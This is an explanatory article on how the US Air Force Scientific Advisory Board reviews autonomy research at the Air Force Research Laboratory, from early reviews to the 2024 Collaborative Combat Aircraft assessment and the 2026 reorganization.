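# The US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's reviews of autonomy research at the Air Force Research Laboratory

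## How a review works and what becomes public

The US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board is a committee of scientists and engineers that advises the Secretary of the Air Force on science and technology. General Henry "Hap" Arnold founded it in 1944, with the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán as its first chair. Its official name has been the Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board since 2022. Its members come from industry, universities, national laboratories and federally funded research centers, and include some retired generals. The board regularly judges the work of the Air Force Research Laboratory, which does research for both the Air Force and the Space Force.

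The laboratory has about 11,000 military, civilian and contractor staff and an $8 billion portfolio, according to *Air Force Research Laboratory*, a fact sheet from its parent command, Air Force Materiel Command. Each of its directorates is responsible for a technical field. The older ones included information, sensors, munitions, aerospace systems and human effectiveness. Autonomy had no directorate of its own, although the laboratory lists an Autonomy Capability Team among its other organizations.

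In 2026 the laboratory merged most of these units. In *AFRL redesigns for strategic advantage*, it called this its most significant reorganization in nearly 30 years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL Restructures amid Pentagon's Innovation Reform Effort*, one directorate now covers information, sensors and directed energy, and another covers munitions and aerospace systems. The magazine places human effectiveness projects in a new Foundational Technology Directorate, but the fact sheet still lists a Human Effectiveness Directorate inside the 711th Human Performance Wing. The 2024 review documents use the older names.

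Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions toward a goal without step-by-step human direction. Human-machine teaming is the division of work between people and autonomous systems, including how they communicate and when people rely on the machine. For instance, the Air Force Research Laboratory (2025) wants operators to be able to delegate tasks to large, self-managed teams of different vehicles. Transition is when a technology moves from research into a funded acquisition program or operational use. A program of record, a common phrase in the board's documents, is an acquisition program with its own approved place in the defense budget.

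### The charter

Under its 2022 charter, the Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board studies topics that the Secretary considers critical, recommends uses of technology, and independently reviews the "quality and relevance" of the department's science and technology programs. The charter does not define either word. It limits the board to 20 members, who receive travel expenses but no pay. The board is expected to meet about four times a year.

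The board only advises. Salaried officers and Air Force employees make every decision that follows, so a poor review does not by itself end a project or redirect funding. The board can judge a line of research and the plan for getting it into service, but it may not advise on individual procurements, including which company should win a contract.

The charter lasts two years, and the board ends unless the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, renews it. The department announced the latest renewal on May 6, 2026, in the Federal Register notice *Renewal of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Govly, a contracting site, summarizes that notice in *Renewal of Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (2026) and lists the annual cost as about $3.87 million. The estimate in the 2022 charter was $840,622, with personnel counted separately,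 so the two figures probably do not cover the same costs.

The department has also appointed 14 new members, including the chair, Pamela R. Evans, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force appoints 14 members to Scientific Advisory Board*. This turnover is unusually large. Under the instruction on advisory committees that the Department of the Air Force (2026) amended in April, a selection board typically picks candidates for a quarter of the seats each year. The selection board includes the advisory board's executive directors, its chair or vice chair, and, when available, the chief scientist of the Air Force and the chief science officer of the Space Force. The department therefore helps choose the people who review its research, though the laboratory has no seat on the selection board.

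### From terms of reference to outbrief

The three 2024 reviews are unusually well documented. They covered directed energy weapons, spectrum warfare (the contest over who can use the electromagnetic spectrum), and mission systems for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with crewed fighters. The spectrum warfare review is a reasonable example of how a review proceeds.

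A review begins with terms of reference, which set out what the board must examine and deliver. The charter does not allow the board to work without them. The Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Terms of Reference* for the spectrum review defines the task as an independent assessment of the laboratory's efforts in the field. The board had to consider the missions and the foreign systems that threaten them, then judge near-term programs for technical feasibility, operational viability and cost-effectiveness. It had to examine medium- and long-term research plans, including ways to move results into service quickly. It also had to identify strengths and issues, recommend improvements, and look for research that might lead to breakthroughs. Autonomy appears only in the item on breakthroughs, as "cognitive support" for the autonomy of spectrum missions.

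The same document required several parts of the laboratory to take part, including the sensors, information, munitions, aerospace systems, space vehicles and integrated capabilities directorates, the office that funds basic research, and AFWERX, the department's innovation arm. The board could meet their staff and ask them for information. The terms of reference assign the work to the full board and name no individual reviewers. If a subcommittee had done the work, the charter would have barred its members from reporting directly to any official and required them to submit their findings through the full board.

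The reviewers then meet with the researchers. Each review lasts a week and covers relevant programs from across the laboratory, according to the website of the Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board. Less is known about the daily schedule. *AFRL receives high ratings in SAB review* (Dailey, 2011), an article about a 2010 review, mentions talks and posters by laboratory scientists, with awards for the best.

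The board then presents its findings and recommendations in a briefing called the outbrief. The full board met on June 25 and 26, 2024, at the Aerospace Corporation in El Segundo, California, to finalize and vote on the year's results. The Federal Register's *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) lists one hour for each of the three reviews, including the vote. An hour leaves little time to debate a week of evidence, so most of the drafting and disagreement probably came earlier. Most of the remaining time went to threat briefings and technical presentations.

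After the vote, the terms of reference require a briefing to six recipients:

- the Secretary of the Air Force
- the assistant secretary for acquisition
- the assistant secretary for space acquisition
- the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer
- the commander of Air Force Materiel Command
- the commander of the laboratory

The board's chair also sends the Secretary a report. All six recipients work inside the department. The laboratory's commander hears the results, but the terms of reference don't require the laboratory to respond to the recommendations, and they set no date for checking whether it has acted on them.

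### What the reviewers judge

According to the board, reviewers examine the laboratory's science, people, strategy, resources, focus, facilities and results. From these they assess the technical quality of the work and its ability to support the department's missions.

Good research is not always relevant to the Air Force's needs. Suppose a team writes software that lets six small drones divide a search area among themselves. The mathematics is new, the staff are excellent and the flight tests succeed, so reviewers have good reason to rate the science, the people and the results highly. But if the drones depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam within minutes, the work has little relevance to the war it is meant for. Even if the team fixes the link, the project might stall because the software needs a processor too heavy for the aircraft or because no acquisition office has budgeted for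 it. The research would then be good and relevant, but the transition would have failed. A routine adaptation of known software for an aircraft that the Air Force is already buying, on the other hand, may be highly relevant but scientifically dull.

The 2024 terms of reference lean toward practical use. "Impactful technologies are those that transition to operations", the board wrote in the background to the spectrum review, and it promised to assess both technologies close to transition and those with high longer-term potential.

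### Reviews and studies

The board's studies are separate from its reviews. A review starts from the laboratory's own programs, while a study addresses a question that the Secretary sets and need not assess the laboratory. A study may therefore include criticism of how the Air Force buys or operates autonomous aircraft without judging the researchers, so readers cannot treat its conclusions as review findings.

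The board sometimes calls a review a "study", as it does three times in its terms of reference for the spectrum review. The board's public list of studies also includes entries such as "In-House Labs" (1962) and "Human Resources Laboratory" (1971 and 1979) that, judging by their titles, seem to be assessments of laboratories. They date from a period when standing panels on particular technologies reported regularly to the Air Force. By the early 1980s the board had replaced the panels with temporary study teams.

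Studies are also much easier to find. The list goes back to 1945 and refers readers to the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's archive of research reports, which may require them to register. The department has also released abstracts, many of them in 2025. Werner Dahm, then the board's chair, gave reporters a "high-level summary" of each of the three studies for 2015, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Scientific Advisory Board Recommends Open Architectures In Potential UAV Upgrades*.

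### Closed meetings and public documents

The board is a federal advisory committee, and the law generally requires such committees to hold open meetings. Its charter accordingly requires the board to deliberate on subcommittee advice at a "publicly noticed and open" meeting, subject to the Government in the Sunshine Act. That act allows an agency to close a meeting on certain grounds, including classified information.

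The department used this ground in June 2024. The Administrative Assistant of the Air Force, after consulting the General Counsel, agreed that the public interest required a closed meeting because the discussions would involve classified matters. The Federal Register notice lists both days as fully closed. The public could still send written statements, which the board's federal officer had to pass on to board members.

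The public records of a review mostly cover its arrangements and scope. Meeting notices give the date, place, agenda and legal reason for closing the meeting. Some terms of reference are public, including all three from 2024, which carry a public-release number. No report of a science and technology review appears to be public, either in full or as an abstract.

The closest thing to a released result is the 2011 article that Dailey wrote for the laboratory. It reports that the Directed Energy Directorate received three ratings of outstanding, ten of excellent and seven of satisfactory in the 2010 review. According to the article, the board also praised the directorate's staff, facilities and disciplined approach to investment. The article mentions no weaknesses, does not match ratings to programs, and covers lasers and high-power microwaves rather than autonomy. It is weak evidence because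 the organization under review chose what to repeat, but it does show that the board once gave ratings. The 2024 terms of reference call for strengths, issues and recommendations and do not mention ratings.

Some findings from a closed meeting may be unclassified. The legal ground for closing a meeting is that the discussion includes classified matters, but a remark that a team has too few software engineers might not reveal any. The charter opens the board's records to inspection and copying, subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold properly classified material. A requester could in principle obtain the rest of a review report.

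### How the Army's laboratory compares

The Army publishes far more about reviews of its research laboratory. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the US government, conducts them. For the National Academies' *2023 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024), panels of outside experts visited two of the laboratory's sites in the summer and fall of 2023 and worked through nine assessment questions. (DEVCOM is the Army command to which the laboratory belongs.) The assessments cover the laboratory's eleven fields over three years, and the published chapters include comments on individual projects.

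Some of those comments concern human-machine teaming. The assessors watched demonstrations in which people gave instructions in ordinary language to simplified simulations of robots. They concluded that the exchanges did not look realistic given what the actual robots could do then or in the near future. The National Academies recommended that the language and robotics groups cooperate more closely. They also called for field experiments with more robots and people, because theory and simulation might not reveal flaws that appear only as teams grow.

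The National Academies' *Panel on Assessment of Military Information Sciences* also includes biographies of the reviewers. The chair, the roboticist Charles Thorpe, once led a group that took part in the Army laboratory's own demonstrations of unmanned ground vehicles, a connection readers can take into account. For the Air Force reviews of 2024, the board's membership is public, but the terms of reference do not list who examined which program.

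Published reviews can still be critical. The National Academies' *2024 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2025) found the laboratory's network, cyber and computational research short of in-house expertise and equipment, and judged that the shortage was holding the work back.

The Army's reviews are not fully public either. The 2023 assessment covered four fields, and the National Academies published their findings on three of them. For the fourth, energy sciences, they had no conclusions or recommendations that they could release. The reviews also differ in purpose. The Academies mainly assess scientific and technical quality, whereas the Air Force board must also measure research against foreign weapons and war plans. Much of that second judgment would have to stay classified under any system. This is less true of criticism of staffing, equipment and the design of experiments,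 which the Academies publish. The board examines much the same things under people, resources and facilities.

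## Reviews before 2020

The board assessed Air Force laboratories long before it began doing so on a schedule. Its public list of reports includes the 1962 report on in-house laboratories and three reports, from 1971, 1974 and 1979, on the Human Resources Laboratory, which studied how to select and train personnel. The list names no other Air Force laboratory more than once. It gives only titles, so the reason for the repeated reviews is uncertain. The laboratory may have been in trouble, or one of the board's standing panels may simply have taken an interest in it. The panel on psychology and the social sciences had already reported on personnel and training research in 1967.

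### How the reviews became regular

By the early 1980s those panels were gone. In its own history, the Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board says it began regular reviews of the laboratories "along the way", without giving a year. The list of studies doesn't help date them, because none of its titles from before 2000 is a quality review. The reviews may have replaced work that the panels used to do. A panel that followed electronics year after year would have known the electronics laboratories better than a study team that broke up after one report.

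The Air Force once spread its research across 14 locations, according to *Status and Health of the Department of Defense (DoD) Science and Technology* (Walker, 2012), testimony by the Air Force official then responsible for science policy. The Air Force merged them into four "superlabs" in 1990 and into a single Air Force Research Laboratory in 1997.

Regular reviews can be clearly traced back to about 1998, soon after that merger. The National Research Council's *Effectiveness of Air Force Science and Technology Program Changes* (2003), a report that Congress had required, notes in its chapter on funding that the board had "scrubbed the content of the program in great detail" for the previous five years.

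The committee then used the reviews to argue for a larger research budget. To start work in a new field, the Air Force can either cut weaker projects or find more money. The committee had seven months and the program had more than 200 projects, so it did not examine the research itself. It presumed that the board had reviewed the research thoroughly and competently, and inferred that much of the new work would need new money. It recommended that the research budget grow by 2 percent a year above inflation.

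Even if the board had weeded out every poor project, a good project could still matter less than a new one, which weakens the inference. The presumption is also little evidence about the laboratory. The committee heard from the board but had no basis for confirming its judgments, because the technical content of the program was outside the committee's task. The chapters on funding and planning contain no ratings of any directorate.

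In 2000 the Air Force began to hold "S&T Summits", at which the Secretary, the Chief of Staff and other senior leaders examined the research program. According to the National Academies chapter *Workforce, Planning, and Advocacy and Visibility*, one purpose of the summits was to consider the findings of the board's quality reviews, and the November 2000 summit did so. That summit ended with 13 action items, but the chapter does not trace any of them to a review.

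The Air Force had planned two summits a year but could not get its leaders together that often. It held one in October 2001 and canceled the next, due in December 2002. The committee wanted summits every year. It also suggested that the board review the quality of the Air Force's long-term research plan. In that review, the board would have judged the choice of projects as well as the projects themselves.

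### Which directorates, and how often

Only one document gives the interval between reviews. In an article on the 2010 review of the Directed Energy Directorate, Dailey describes it as taking place every two years. The board looked at five major technical competencies and a variety of programs within each. It gave 20 ratings, so it was rating something smaller than a competency, perhaps individual programs.

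It is uncertain whether the other directorates had the same schedule. The known reviews of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the laboratory's basic research arm, took place in 2012 and 2016, which fits either a two-year or a four-year cycle. No public document explains how the board chose which directorates to review, though it would have had little choice if each was reviewed every two years.

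Reviewing every area of the laboratory's research every two years would have meant about five reviews a year, on top of the board's studies. The research budget proposed for 2003 had ten areas, made up of basic research and nine technical areas that roughly matched the laboratory's directorates. The board was larger then, with 50 members in 2007 compared with a limit of 20 today.

Reviews of individual directorates were poorly suited to autonomy because no single directorate was responsible for it. The 2003 budget had headings for areas such as propulsion, sensors and munitions, but none for autonomy. Human effectiveness and information, two areas likely to include autonomy research, each had about 6 percent of the total. A team reviewing one directorate would have seen the sensors, the software or the pilots, but not necessarily how they worked together. The board's later reviews of whole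 mission areas avoid this problem, at least in principle.

### The 2004 and 2016 reviews

The board presented the findings of its 2004 Science and Technology Quality Review at the Pentagon on March 8, 2005. *HQ USAF Scientific Advisory Board* (2005), the Federal Register notice of the meeting, refers to "Air Force Research Laboratory programs" without naming a directorate or field, and none of the findings seem to be public. The Air Force closed the meeting because the discussion would include classified information and information belonging to contractors. Protecting contractors' information matters for autonomy because companies do much of the laboratory's research and may not want competitors to hear how their software performed.

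By 2014 the board's meeting notices were longer but gave no more information about the reviews. That April the board met at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and discussed its review of the laboratory's investments, according to the Federal Register's *US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board Notice of Meeting* (2014). The sessions at the base were closed, and the public could attend only a 90-minute session on a sexual assault study, held at a Las Vegas hotel.

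The reviews of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research are a partial exception to this secrecy. In 2012 the board's review coincided for the first time with the office's own annual review, in which program managers present their work to outside scientists. Boland reported in *AFOSR Adds Features, Influences Future in Annual Review*, published in the magazine SIGNAL, that board members and anyone else with an internet connection could follow the talks online. The public could therefore watch much of the evidence, but not the board's deliberations.

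The office's chief scientist, Thomas Hussey, told the magazine that the office already planned to change its mathematics and computer science portfolios. Basic research on autonomy would likely fall under computer science. The board had not yet given its advice, so these plans cannot have been a response to its findings.

Four years later, the attendance rules were stricter. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research admitted only government civilians and military personnel to the review of March 7 to 11, 2016, in Arlington, Virginia, and expressly excluded government contractors. It gave no reason. Classification is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since most basic research ends up in open journals. Concern about contractors' information or the office's funding plans seems at least as likely.

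The announced sessions ran from the afternoon of March 7 to late morning on March 10 and totaled 19 hours, including any breaks. The board presumably spent the rest of the week conferring and writing. In 2001 the laboratory had 132 basic research projects. If the portfolio was still about that size, the board had less than nine minutes for each, so it must have sampled the projects or judged whole groups of them. No finding from this review appears to be public either.

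### The autonomy research of 2015

The best public account of the autonomy research available for the board to review is *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* (Zacharias, 2015), written testimony to a House subcommittee by Greg Zacharias, then chief scientist of the Air Force. The testimony, in which he also thanked Congress for its support, is his own description of the research and not a verdict of the board. Zacharias sorted the work into four areas that the Defense Science Board, a separate committee that advises the Pentagon, had set out in 2012.

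One area was machine perception, reasoning and intelligence. Much of the military's interest was in "autonomy in motion", meaning robots and uncrewed vehicles, but the laboratory also worked on "autonomy at rest", such as software for intelligence analysts. The Human Effectiveness Directorate ran a test bed that imitated an analysts' workplace. One of its products was the Internet Relay Chat Coordinate Extractor, which, judging by its name, extracted map coordinates from chat messages. Zacharias presented it as a way to save labor now and a step toward software that would direct analysts' attention by itself. The board's two standards were relevance and novelty, and a tool like this may well have been more relevant than novel.

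The research on human interaction with autonomous systems studied a better-known subject, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over an F-16 and pulls it up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The laboratory developed the system with four other organizations, and by late 2015 it had reportedly saved two pilots. It is useful only if pilots leave it switched on. Zacharias noted that too little trust in a good system leads to disuse and too much trust in a poor one leads to accidents.

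The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Human Effectiveness Directorate therefore sponsored a two-year study of what had influenced the trust of engineers, managers, test pilots and operational pilots. A four-year field study was under way to see how pilots' trust changed with experience. The 2016 review of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research began less than four months after the testimony, so the board may have heard about this work.

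For teams of autonomous systems, the near-term goal was to control six or fewer vehicles together, and the long-term goal was swarms of weapons. Zacharias's main example was a planned demonstration of an "attritable" strike aircraft, one cheap enough to lose in combat, for which the laboratory was still collecting proposals. The example is odd because the project was about the price of an aircraft, not how several of them cooperate.

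IMPACT, a planning system that Zacharias mentioned elsewhere in the testimony, fits the heading better. Its designers wanted people to direct air, ground and sea vehicles by calling "plays", as a coach does, while software worked out the details. It was one of seven projects that shared $15 million a year from the Defense Department, and the only one the laboratory led.

The last area was testing and verification. Zacharias gave four reasons why autonomous systems are hard to test:

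- Complex software can behave in ways that nobody foresaw.
- The possible combinations of inputs and surroundings are too many to try.
- Tests with live operators take time, which limits how many the Air Force can run.
- A system that learns may behave differently after it has passed.

The laboratory's answer included run-time validation, which checks that a system is operating safely while it is in use. For example, if a drone's flight software had kept learning since its last test, a run-time check would monitor its behavior in the air, so that safety would not depend entirely on a test of an earlier version. Researchers were also considering whether to license autonomous systems somewhat as the Air Force licenses pilots.

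### Ratings and claims of influence

No rating or comment on any of this work from a review before 2020 appears to be public. The board's 2010 ratings, which Dailey reported, do not cover autonomy. The closest documents are the laboratory's own. In a briefing, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *711th Human Performance Wing Mission Overview* (2014), the wing's commander listed human-machine teaming as one of the "revolutionary" efforts among the Human Effectiveness Directorate's 31 programs, alongside non-invasive brain stimulation. Walker praised the laboratory's basic research to the Senate in 2012, citing a list of best inventions in *Time* magazine as the outside endorsement.

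The 2014 briefing shows that the laboratory and the board also had ties outside the reviews. It lists three "key SAB contributors" to the board's 2012 report on aircraft oxygen systems, which followed trouble with the F-22. One of them, Morley Stone, was the laboratory's chief technology officer by 2015 and had earlier led the Defense Department's coordinating group on autonomy research. The board therefore sometimes relied on the expertise of an organization it also had to evaluate, which is probably unavoidable in a specialized field.

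Heidi Shyu, the board's chair and a vice president at Raytheon, made a stronger claim for its influence on the laboratory. She said the board had set the directorates technical challenges that "spurred the development of technologies at a faster pace", and that in several cases the laboratory had exceeded them. Wiggins quoted her in *Scientific Advisory Board helps move ideas from concept to reality*, an April 2007 article that DefenceTalk reprinted that month.

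Shyu did not name a challenge or a directorate. The article's two examples are both studies. *New World Vistas*, from 1995, was a ten-year forecast of technology. A 1996 study of unmanned aircraft led, by Shyu's account, to the X-45, an experimental uncrewed combat aircraft that first flew in 2002. If that is right, the 1996 study is a good example of the board's influence on autonomy, although the X-45 came out of a program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which is not part of the laboratory. We also can't tell whether six years from study to first flight was fast without knowing how long it would have taken otherwise. The board's challenges may still have sped up the directorates' work, since people tend to work faster when outside experts are coming back to check. To support that claim, Shyu would have needed to give at least one project's schedule before and after the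 board's challenge.

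## Reviews since 2020 and the assessment of Collaborative Combat Aircraft research

The board's meeting notices give dates for the reviews after 2019 but little information about their subjects. According to the Federal Register, the board planned to finalize its fiscal year 2020 review on January 15, 2020, in Irvine, California. The federal fiscal year begins in October, so the reviewers had probably visited the laboratory the previous fall. The schedule allowed one hour for both finalizing the review and starting work on the year's studies.

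The board took up the next year's results at a remote meeting on January 11, 2021. The Department of the Air Force's *U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2020) calls the review a "Portfolio Review" but doesn't explain the term. It may mean that the board looked at how the laboratory divided its effort among projects, much as the National Research Council's committee had proposed in 2003. It may also have been only a change of label, since the 2023 notice went back to the old term. The agenda set aside an hour for the briefing and deliberations, then five minutes for the vote and closing remarks.

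There was probably no review for fiscal year 2022. The Defense Department suspended the board while examining all of the department's advisory committees, and the board's operations did not resume for 13 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Forces Scientific Advisory Board Welcomes New Chair*. They restarted in March 2022, when Nils Sandell, a former official of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, became chair, so the board was inactive in January, when it would normally have voted. It still carried out two studies that year, including one on Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and scheduled their final briefings for October, according to the Department of the Air Force (2022).

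The agenda for the January 24, 2023 meeting allotted 45 minutes to the fiscal 2023 review. The Department of the Air Force (2023) published the notice on January 26, two days after the meeting. In March 2024, the Department of the Air Force (2024) again published the notice late, five days after the meeting. Both meetings were closed, so the delays did not affect attendance, but anyone who relied on the notices could not send a written statement beforehand.

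### Reviewing missions instead of directorates

The 2024 reviews took longer to prepare. The agenda for March 30, 2023, almost 15 months before the scheduled vote, already included an update on them (Department of the Air Force, 2023). Their results were also allotted three hours, compared with an hour or less in earlier years.

Each of the three reviews covered a mission area and drew on many parts of the laboratory. The Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board generally describes its reviews as "cross-cutting". Six organizations took part in all three: the sensors, munitions, aerospace systems and integrated capabilities directorates, the Systems Technology Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research.

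A review of this kind can reveal duplicated or missing work. Suppose the information and aerospace systems directorates are each writing software to plan a drone's route. Each project may look sound on its own, but a team that sees both in the same week can ask why the laboratory is paying for the same work twice. The team may also notice that neither directorate has worked out what the drone should do when it loses contact with its pilot, because each assumed the other was doing it.

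Reviewing by mission area gives the board less detail about each research group. Ten organizations took part in the review of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, so a five-day week would have left half a day for each. The board can miss a weak group if the mission area as a whole looks healthy, and it may not review a group at all if the group's work fits none of the year's missions. Progress is also harder to follow, because a mission area may come up only once. When the board rates the same directorate every two years, the Secretary can see whether it is improving.

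Autonomy, which had no directorate of its own, probably benefits from the change. Basic research on machine learning may suffer, because it can be useful to five missions without being central to any of them.

### The aircraft and its limits

The Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Terms of Reference Science & Technology Review* for mission systems on Collaborative Combat Aircraft is the fullest public description of what the board examined. Mission systems are the equipment an aircraft needs for its task, such as sensors, radios and computers, as opposed to the airframe and engine. The Air Force planned to build at least 1,000 of the aircraft in the "near-term", though the document does not give a date for reaching that number. It expected to field the first in 2028 and have an early operational capability by 2030.

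Collaborative Combat Aircraft would fly with fifth- and sixth-generation fighters. To keep the fighter pilot's workload acceptable, they would operate semi-autonomously, carrying out the pilot's directions without step-by-step control. For example, a pilot might direct two of them to search the airspace ahead. Having to approve every step would be like flying two more aircraft, but if no further approval were required, they might use up their fuel on a search the pilot no longer wants. The terms of reference don't define "acceptable" or set a number of aircraft per pilot.

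The other main constraint was cost, size, weight and power. The aircraft had to be much cheaper than crewed fighters, and a sensor that costs $1 million more than its rival adds $1 billion across a fleet of 1,000. Size, weight and power limit autonomy more directly. A more capable processor can run better software, but it also draws more power and gives off more heat, and the aircraft has to carry equipment to supply the power and remove the heat.

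The plan was to spread equipment across several aircraft and change the mix for each mission. One aircraft might carry a radar and another the missiles. This makes each aircraft cheaper, but the autonomy software has to coordinate aircraft with different capabilities and adjust when the enemy shoots down the one with the radar.

In the background section, the board also credits the laboratory with "significant accomplishments" in mission systems. Such praise is odd in the instructions for an independent assessment, though it may only be courtesy.

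### What the board had to examine

The reviewers had to start with how the Air Force meant to use the aircraft, comparing the fighter acquisition office's plans with the ideas that industry and Air Combat Command, which trains and equips the fighter force, were exploring. From these they had to work out what the mission systems needed to do and the limits on their size, weight, heat and cost. This was mainly a test of whether the research was relevant. If the acquisition office and Air Combat Command had different plans, the laboratory could do excellent work for the wrong one through little fault of its researchers.

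The board next had to examine the laboratory's own technology in five areas: architectures, autonomy, weapons, processors and mission systems. It had to find gaps and opportunities in the work needed for near-term delivery and for transition to a program of record. By this practical standard, autonomy software that flew well in a simulator would still have a gap if nobody had adapted it to the aircraft's processor. Such a finding would concern relevance and transition more than the quality of the underlying research, which might be very good.

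The board also had to review the laboratory's plans for technology transition, giving priority to operational impact and cost-effectiveness, and to consider ways to speed it up. Research that needed six more years would be too late for the first aircraft, due in 2028.

For the medium and long term, the reviewers were to look for research on other aircraft that the laboratory could redirect to Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Redirecting existing work can make it more relevant without the expense of starting again, but it can also do harm. For example, a team studying how large numbers of cheap drones cooperate might have to drop its most original work to help a few expensive drones fly alongside a fighter.

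The last two items in the terms of reference deal most directly with scientific quality. One covers the programs' strengths and issues, and the other covers research that might lead to breakthroughs. The terms set no standard for judging quality, such as comparison with the best university groups.

None of the items mentions pilot workload, trust or testing, although the concept depends on pilots being able to direct the aircraft without strain. The human effectiveness directorate took part, and "autonomy" is broad enough to include these subjects, so the reviewers could have raised them. But the terms of reference for the directed energy review explicitly cover experiments, demonstrations and vulnerability assessments. Autonomy needed the same attention at least as much, because autonomous systems are so hard to test, for reasons Zacharias gave Congress in 2015.

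### Autonomy in the spectrum warfare review

The terms of reference for spectrum warfare include "cognitive support" for autonomy. This probably means software that recognizes an unfamiliar radar or jammer and adapts to it, which engineers often call cognitive electronic warfare. It could also mean software that helps a human operator think, but that is less likely, partly because the human effectiveness directorate did not take part in this review.

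The board also had to consider whether the laboratory's programs could withstand foreign interference, especially in "secure and affordable data links", and this item may have mattered more for Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The less reliable the link between pilot and aircraft, the more the aircraft must decide for itself, so a weakness found in one review could have changed the priorities in the other. The board was due to vote on both reviews on the same day and could have taken this into account.

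### The votes of June 2024

The Department of the Air Force (2024) scheduled the three briefings and votes for June 25, two in the morning and one after lunch. The agenda numbers them but does not show which number goes with which subject. No result appears to be public, and the three votes may not all have taken place as planned.

By voting in favor, the board would approve a briefing that might praise the laboratory's autonomy research, criticize it or do both, so we would learn little from the vote alone.

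In April 2024, two months before the scheduled vote, the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to continue developing the first aircraft. Formal findings would have come too late to influence that choice, and the charter barred the board from advising on it. The findings could still have affected the laboratory's research or later versions of the aircraft.

### The pause and the new board

In March 2025 the Office of the Secretary of Defense again halted all the board's operations, for 45 days from March 7. The Department of the Air Force (2025) canceled a meeting planned for March 27 and 28 because of the halt. It had announced the meeting on March 14, a week after the halt took effect, so it seems the staff who publish the notices had not yet received the order.

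The canceled agenda listed four studies and no review of the laboratory (Department of the Air Force, 2025). The omission doesn't rule out a planned review for 2025, because the March 2024 agenda also omitted the reviews, which the board was scheduled to vote on three months later.

The 45-day period that began on March 7, 2025, ended on April 21. The next clear sign of activity is the board's renewal in May 2026. The previous renewal notice (Federal Register, 2024) listed independent reviews of the "quality and relevance" of research among the board's duties. Govly's summary of the 2026 notice mentions only advice on science and technology programs. It probably omits the reviews for brevity, because Smith (2026), in *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*, still describes reviews of the laboratory as part of the board's work.

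The U.S. Air Force announced the 14 appointments on July 20, 2026. It called all of them new members, but one of them, Sandell, joined the board in 2016 and became its chair in 2022. The board therefore still has at least one member who knows how the earlier reviews went.

Some of the others have ties to organizations that a review might affect. Smith reports that several members once held senior posts at large contractors, NASA or the laboratory, and that the appointees' organizations include the defense company RTX. Collins Aerospace, part of RTX, is competing to supply the autonomy software for Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In 2024 the board did not expect its review of these aircraft to involve any "particular matters" under the federal conflict-of-interest law, which include decisions about a specific contract. The board would have to be more careful in a new review of the same subject,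 perhaps by excluding some members from parts of it.

It is unclear whether reviews have resumed. No notice or result of a laboratory review after June 2024 appears to be public. In its July announcement, the U.S. Air Force promised advice on speeding up technology development but did not mention reviewing the laboratory. With so many new members, the board may not have started a review, or it may have started one without publicity, since there is seldom a public record of its laboratory visits.

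### A reorganized laboratory

Any new review will cover a laboratory with a different structure. Judging by the list that the Air Force Research Laboratory published, the April 2026 reorganization moved nine of the ten organizations in the 2024 review of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, in whole or in part, into four new directorates.

| Organization in the 2024 review | Place since April 2026 |
|---|---|
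| Information; sensors | Information and Spectrum Warfare Directorate |
| Munitions; aerospace systems | Air Warfare Directorate |
| Human effectiveness (its projects); materials and manufacturing; Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Foundational Technology Directorate |
| Integrated capabilities (in part); AFWERX | Technology Transition Office |
| Systems Technology Office | Unchanged |

The new directorates look more like the mission areas of the 2024 reviews, so the board could now examine a single directorate and still see much of the work on a mission. However, autonomy research is still split among three places, with separate work on aircraft, information and people.

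The laboratory has also taken on some of the board's task. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it has set up planning teams to spot technology gaps and other groups to match research to the needs and schedules of acquisition offices. A laboratory spokesperson told the magazine that the two main measures of progress would be how long technology takes to mature and how fast it reaches acquisition offices. Both measure speed rather than the quality of the science, so outside reviewers would clearly still be useful to judge that.

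The board's reviews may be needed even more because the laboratory wants to take more risk. Censer, the editor-in-chief of *Aerospace America*, reported in June 2026 on a talk by Venke Sankaran, chief scientist of the Air Warfare Directorate. Sankaran said that the laboratory used to finish each stage of development before it began the next and now has to overlap them. Overlapping saves time if the early work is sound, but a fault in that work may not turn up until the next stage has been built around it.

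### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in 2026

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both the General Atomics FQ-42 and the Anduril FQ-44 into production, four months ahead of schedule, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It planned to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that by September the plan was for at least 500 by 2032. If "near-term" in the 2024 terms of reference meant about 2030, the Air Force has sharply cut its early ambitions, but the phrase is too vague to be sure.

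The program seems to be doing well on cost. The exact price is classified, but in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, program manager Colonel Timothy Helfrich put it at a third of an F-35's or less, roughly under $30 million per aircraft. Testing has been less smooth. A YFQ-42A, General Atomics' prototype, crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026. YFQ-42A test flights stopped for about six weeks and resumed after a software fix, which may or may not have involved the autonomy software.

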